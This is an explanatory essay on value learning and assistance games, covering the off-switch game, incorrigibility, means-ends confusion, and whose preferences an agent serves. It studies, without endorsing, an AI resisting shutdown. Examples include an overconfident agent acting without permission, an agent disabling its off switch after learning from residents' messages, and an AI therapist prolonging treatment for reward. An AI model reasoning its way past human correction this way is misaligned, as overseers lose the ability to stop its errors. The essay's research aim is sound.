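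Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expected her to think this way would conclude only that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. With the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55).

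A robot that assumed her choice simply showed her tastes would be wrong about her, because she chose partly to inform it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map with good and bad places. Across 500 different sets of rewards, the robot learned the rewards better from routes chosen to teach it than from the most efficient routes. It learned best when it expected the person to be fairly rational but not perfectly so.

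### Waiting for permission

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use the same idea to explain why an agent might let people switch it off. The robot has a plan worth U to the human, but doesn't know what U is. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

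Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off.

Suppose the air-quality agent is considering closing the ring road and is uncertain whether the closure would be worth 40 or −50 to the city. The last column of the table assumes the residents judge wrongly 10 percent of the time.

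| Agent's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, residents never wrong | Wait, residents sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 24.0 | 19.6 |
| 90% | 31.0 | 36.0 | 31.9 |
| 99% | 39.1 | 39.6 | 35.6 |

If residents never make mistakes, waiting is always at least as good as acting, because they stop the plan only when it is bad. If residents sometimes make mistakes, the agent stops waiting once it is more than about 92 percent sure the plan is good. Acting without waiting can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

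The probabilities in the table are the agent's own estimates, however, and they may be wrong. If the agent is 99 percent sure that the closure is good, it will go ahead without asking, even if the closure is really worth −50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. They add that designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want can't do much for them.

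They also mention that the human's decision is the only source of information about U in the game, a limitation that seems serious for a general agent. An agent that could find out some other way, such as by reading residents' messages, might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. That would do little harm if it drew the right conclusion, but people would have lost their chance to correct a wrong one.

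### Confident in a wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the set of rewards an agent considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, programmers might let θ vary the importance of soot and sulfur but forget about smells. The agent grants a permit to the malt brewery, and residents try to shut the agent down. Under every θ it considers, the permit does no harm to the air, so the agent can only conclude that the residents have made a mistake. More data won't help, because evidence can't raise the probability of a possibility the agent never considered.

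Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions. For instance, relying on one small module that engineers had checked would be safer than relying on the agent's entire model of what people might want.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related limit for agents that maximize a single stream of rewards. It considers environments where the agent can shut itself down, after which it receives no reward, or permanently replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. The paper concludes that no single reward function can make such an agent meet five standard conditions for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, in every environment of this kind. An agent in an assistance game would have less reason to tamper with its rewards, since a false signal does nothing for the human whose reward it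 is trying to increase. But by shutting down, it would still give up everything it was confident it could achieve for her.

### Larger games and several values

Assistance games are also hard to solve. A joint plan has to specify what the human would do for every possible θ. If she has three actions and there are ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to fill in a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human already knows θ to reduce the complexity of the calculation exponentially. In the example, a computer could find her best action separately for each θ and consider only 30 options. The method also removes the earlier requirement that the human be rational. In the larger problems it made solvable, the simulated human taught the robot, and the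 robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

Another line of work tries to learn which values lie behind a choice. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of several values. Their method learns how well each action serves each value and how much weight each person gives it. They tested it on simulated firefighters and simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network modeled on Shanghai's. The drivers' weights were hard to learn because the values were correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the safest, a driver who takes it could care about speed, safety or both.

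This makes it easier for people to inspect what the system has learned than if it produced a single unexplained reward. But the researchers have to supply the list of values, so the method wouldn't reveal that residents care about smell if smell weren't on the list.

### Preferences and mistakes

All these methods assume some connection between what people want and what they do. *What is ambitious value learning?* asks whether a machine could learn a person's utility function given unlimited computing power and data. The data could include what the person would do in any simulated environment, even if they had false memories of a different life. This idealization leaves out practical problems, such as an agent acting on its estimate before it has learned enough.

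Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even perfect knowledge of a person's behavior would not reveal what the person wants. They model a person as a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, π, and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

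A psychological test for young children shows the difficulty. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a task in which children point at one of two trays, knowing that they will receive the treats from the other one. Many three-year-olds point at the tray with five treats and get two. All these explanations predict that behavior:

| What the child wants | How the child turns wants into actions |
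|---|---|
| More treats | Points at the tray it wants |
| Fewer treats | Points at the tray it doesn't want |
| To point at the fuller tray | Always does what it wants most |
| To avoid pointing at the fuller tray | Always does what it wants least |
| Nothing | Always points at the fuller tray |

Almost everyone would choose the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that explanations like the others fit any behavior, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the person's behavior. Without further assumptions, an agent could therefore make very serious mistakes. Whatever it did, some reward consistent with the evidence would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

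Occam's razor might seem to settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as Legg and Hutter did, and argue that it doesn't help:

1. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to calculate the person's behavior, because a program can run the planner on the reward.
2. A few more lines of code turn that behavior into one of the last three explanations in the table.
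3. Those explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest one that fits.
4. A reasonable explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify the person's biases.

The fourth step is a conjecture, but they give some good reasons for it. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a person's behavior would have to include the size of every such bias in every situation. If this took 1,000 extra bits, a rule that halved an explanation's probability for each bit would make the reasonable explanation 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than the empty ones.

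The result about opposite preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the second row of the table, takes very little code, so simplicity is barely any help in distinguishing a person who wants something from one who wants its opposite.

People make these judgments about each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They also conclude that people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. A language model could probably imitate the judgments, since human writing is full of them, and would surely say that the child wanted more treats. But developers who relied on its answer would be making a normative assumption themselves, that people's usual explanations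 of each other are right. That assumption seems a reasonable place to start, but less so for decisions unlike any that people have written about.

### Means and ends

An AI can misinterpret even a rational person's choices. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and chose them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage an AI can do when it even slightly confuses means with ends.

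They imagine a world with three states: the ordinary state, the means and the end. The agent earns nothing in the ordinary state. At each step it can try to leave, with a small probability ε of reaching the means, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the end, where it earns a large reward M and then returns to the ordinary state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. The worst it could do is stay at the means forever, which earns −1 per step.

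Now suppose the agent learns its reward from someone who thinks ahead. Let r be the person's real reward in each state, and let V be how good it is to be there once future rewards are included. If V is 0 in the ordinary state, it is about 97 at the means and 99 at the end, because the means is only one step from 100 points. The learned reward mixes the two:

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V,

where β is the degree of confusion. With β at 0.05, the means has a learned reward of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9. An agent that stays there earns 3.9 per step by this measure, compared with about 1.02 for going around the full cycle. It therefore stays, and really earns −1 per step. In this example, any β above about 2 percent has the same result.

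Marklund and colleagues' main theorem generalizes this to any fixed level of confusion above zero, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, an agent that maximizes the learned reward will do as badly as possible, because it can collect the small mistaken reward at every step but can reach the real one only rarely. This is consistent with the guarantee about small errors in the discussion of Grace's argument. The error at the means is about 5 points per step, which is small compared with 100 but large compared with the 0.97 that the best behavior earns.

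They also prove that a standard way of training reward models can produce this confusion. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards within two clips. If people instead compare single steps from the same starting point, and prefer the one that leaves the agent better placed for the future, then with enough comparisons the learned reward equals V, apart from a constant. This confusion is complete, and with ε at 0.01 it leads to the worst outcome whenever M is above about 1.01.

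Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result in an Atari experiment. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands obsessively. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing for one minute, then gradually longer. An AI rewarded for the first step could repeat it forever, since curing the patient would end the sessions and the reward.

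The theorem covers only the three-state world, and its authors think their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases. They expect the problem to arise where the best outcomes are rare and an agent can easily stay at an unpleasant step on the way to them. A company would soon notice that its therapist never cured anyone, but it might have to find and correct many such errors one at a time.

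The distinction between means and ends may not be so clear in people. Sotala suggests, as a preliminary theory, that human values are concepts covering situations that were rewarding in the past, and that people have come to value them for their own sake. A child might first like visiting a grandmother because of the biscuits and later love the visits themselves. If Sotala is right, an agent that dismissed everything people first valued as a means would miss much of what they care about.

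### Whose preferences count

An assistance game has one human, but most real decisions affect many people. Suppose the brewery would benefit 600 residents by 1 point each and harm 400 by 2 points each. A majority would vote for it, but the total effect is −200. Adding the points assumes that one resident's point is worth the same as another's, which no observation of their behavior can establish.

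In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats this as a separate source of failure from faulty objectives and from people lacking the information to check what a system does. Even a transparent system that does exactly what its objective says may serve one group while disadvantaging another. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices, and thinks the answer has to come from institutions where the people affected can challenge decisions.

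Two reviews suggest that researchers have often overlooked these questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 articles and defined value alignment as a continuing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups.

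LaCroix is right that better inference can't settle a conflict between people who know exactly what they want. But institutions can't replace the technical work, because if the city council changed its mind about the brewery, its decision would have no effect unless the agent accepted it.

### Extrapolated volition

A designer must also decide whether the agent should serve people's actual preferences, such as the craving of Lewis's reluctant smoker, or improved ones. Actual preferences can fail to cover new situations. In Sotala's example, American law once held that a landowner controlled all the air above the land. The airplane made this unworkable, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld a decision by Congress to treat the air as a public highway. An agent that knew the old rule but not why people had wanted it couldn't have worked out that most landowners would lose very little from the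 change.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a standard called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an AI would aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act on the wishes that agreed with each other under these conditions. It would probably disregard a smoker's craving for cigarettes, and new inventions wouldn't leave it following an outdated rule.

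Extrapolating a person's values might not give a single answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values, and another in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. If the result of reflection depends on such accidents, two equally good extrapolations of the same person's values might disagree, and somebody would have to choose between them.

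An agent meant to serve idealized preferences also has less reason to wait for permission, because it can more easily dismiss people's actual objections. Suppose residents wrongly judge what they now want 10 percent of the time, but wrongly judge what they would want after ideal reflection 40 percent of the time. In the ring-road example, the agent would stop asking permission when it was about 65 percent sure, rather than 92 percent. A designer could perhaps use extrapolated preferences to decide which plans the agent proposes, and give actual people the final say. They would sometimes reject good plans, but they could also stop an agent that had extrapolated badly.

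### Whether a nearly aligned agent would correct itself

If value learning works at all, developers may not need to get everything right at first. An agent that roughly wants what people want would have a reason to find and fix its own errors. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* compares this to a basin, where anything that starts close enough to the bottom ends up there. The essay credits earlier work, including Bostrom's, with applying this idea to value learners. It argues that the idea extends to any sufficiently capable agent whose goals are close enough to human values, because such an agent could work out for itself that it should do value learning.

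The essay sets three conditions:

- The agent must be willing to change how it ranks outcomes. It has to accept that its current ranking may be wrong, and that it can't use this ranking to judge a replacement, since the current ranking would always reject it.
- It must understand that people want it to share their values, and it must care about that.
- Its revisions must bring it closer to human values overall, without taking it out of the basin on the way. This is a difficult research project, so the agent and the people working with it have to be good at research.

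A simple model shows how much the starting point could matter. Suppose an agent misjudges a fraction e of cases, and each revision changes this fraction to 10e². An agent that starts at 5 percent goes to 2.5 percent, then about 0.6 percent, then 0.04 percent. One that starts at 12 percent goes to about 14 percent, then 21 percent, and keeps getting worse. Nobody knows the real formula, or whether the range of starting points that lead to improvement is wide enough for developers to hit on the first try.

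The essay argues that a capable agent could reason its way to the right attitude, which is that its purpose is to do what its makers intended, or should have intended. The premise is that evolved creatures get their purpose from evolution, while made things get theirs from their makers. The essay acknowledges that a model trained on human writing might instead think of itself as a person with its own interests, and recommends making the argument clear during training.

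This reasoning probably would not move an agent that didn't already care. By the essay's definition, the purpose of a human being is to have as many descendants as possible, but people who learn about evolution don't usually adopt that goal. The essay acknowledges that its second condition deals with this by requiring the agent to care from the start. So the argument may explain how an agent that cares could improve, but not how developers can produce one.

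Caring may not be enough either, if the agent is wrong about how wants lead to actions. An agent might want to give children what they want, but assume that they always choose the best way to get it. If it saw a three-year-old point at the fuller tray, it would infer that the child wanted fewer treats. Watching a thousand more children do the same would only make it more certain. A child's complaint could correct the agent, but only if it took the complaint as evidence that its assumption was wrong, and not as another attempt to get fewer treats.
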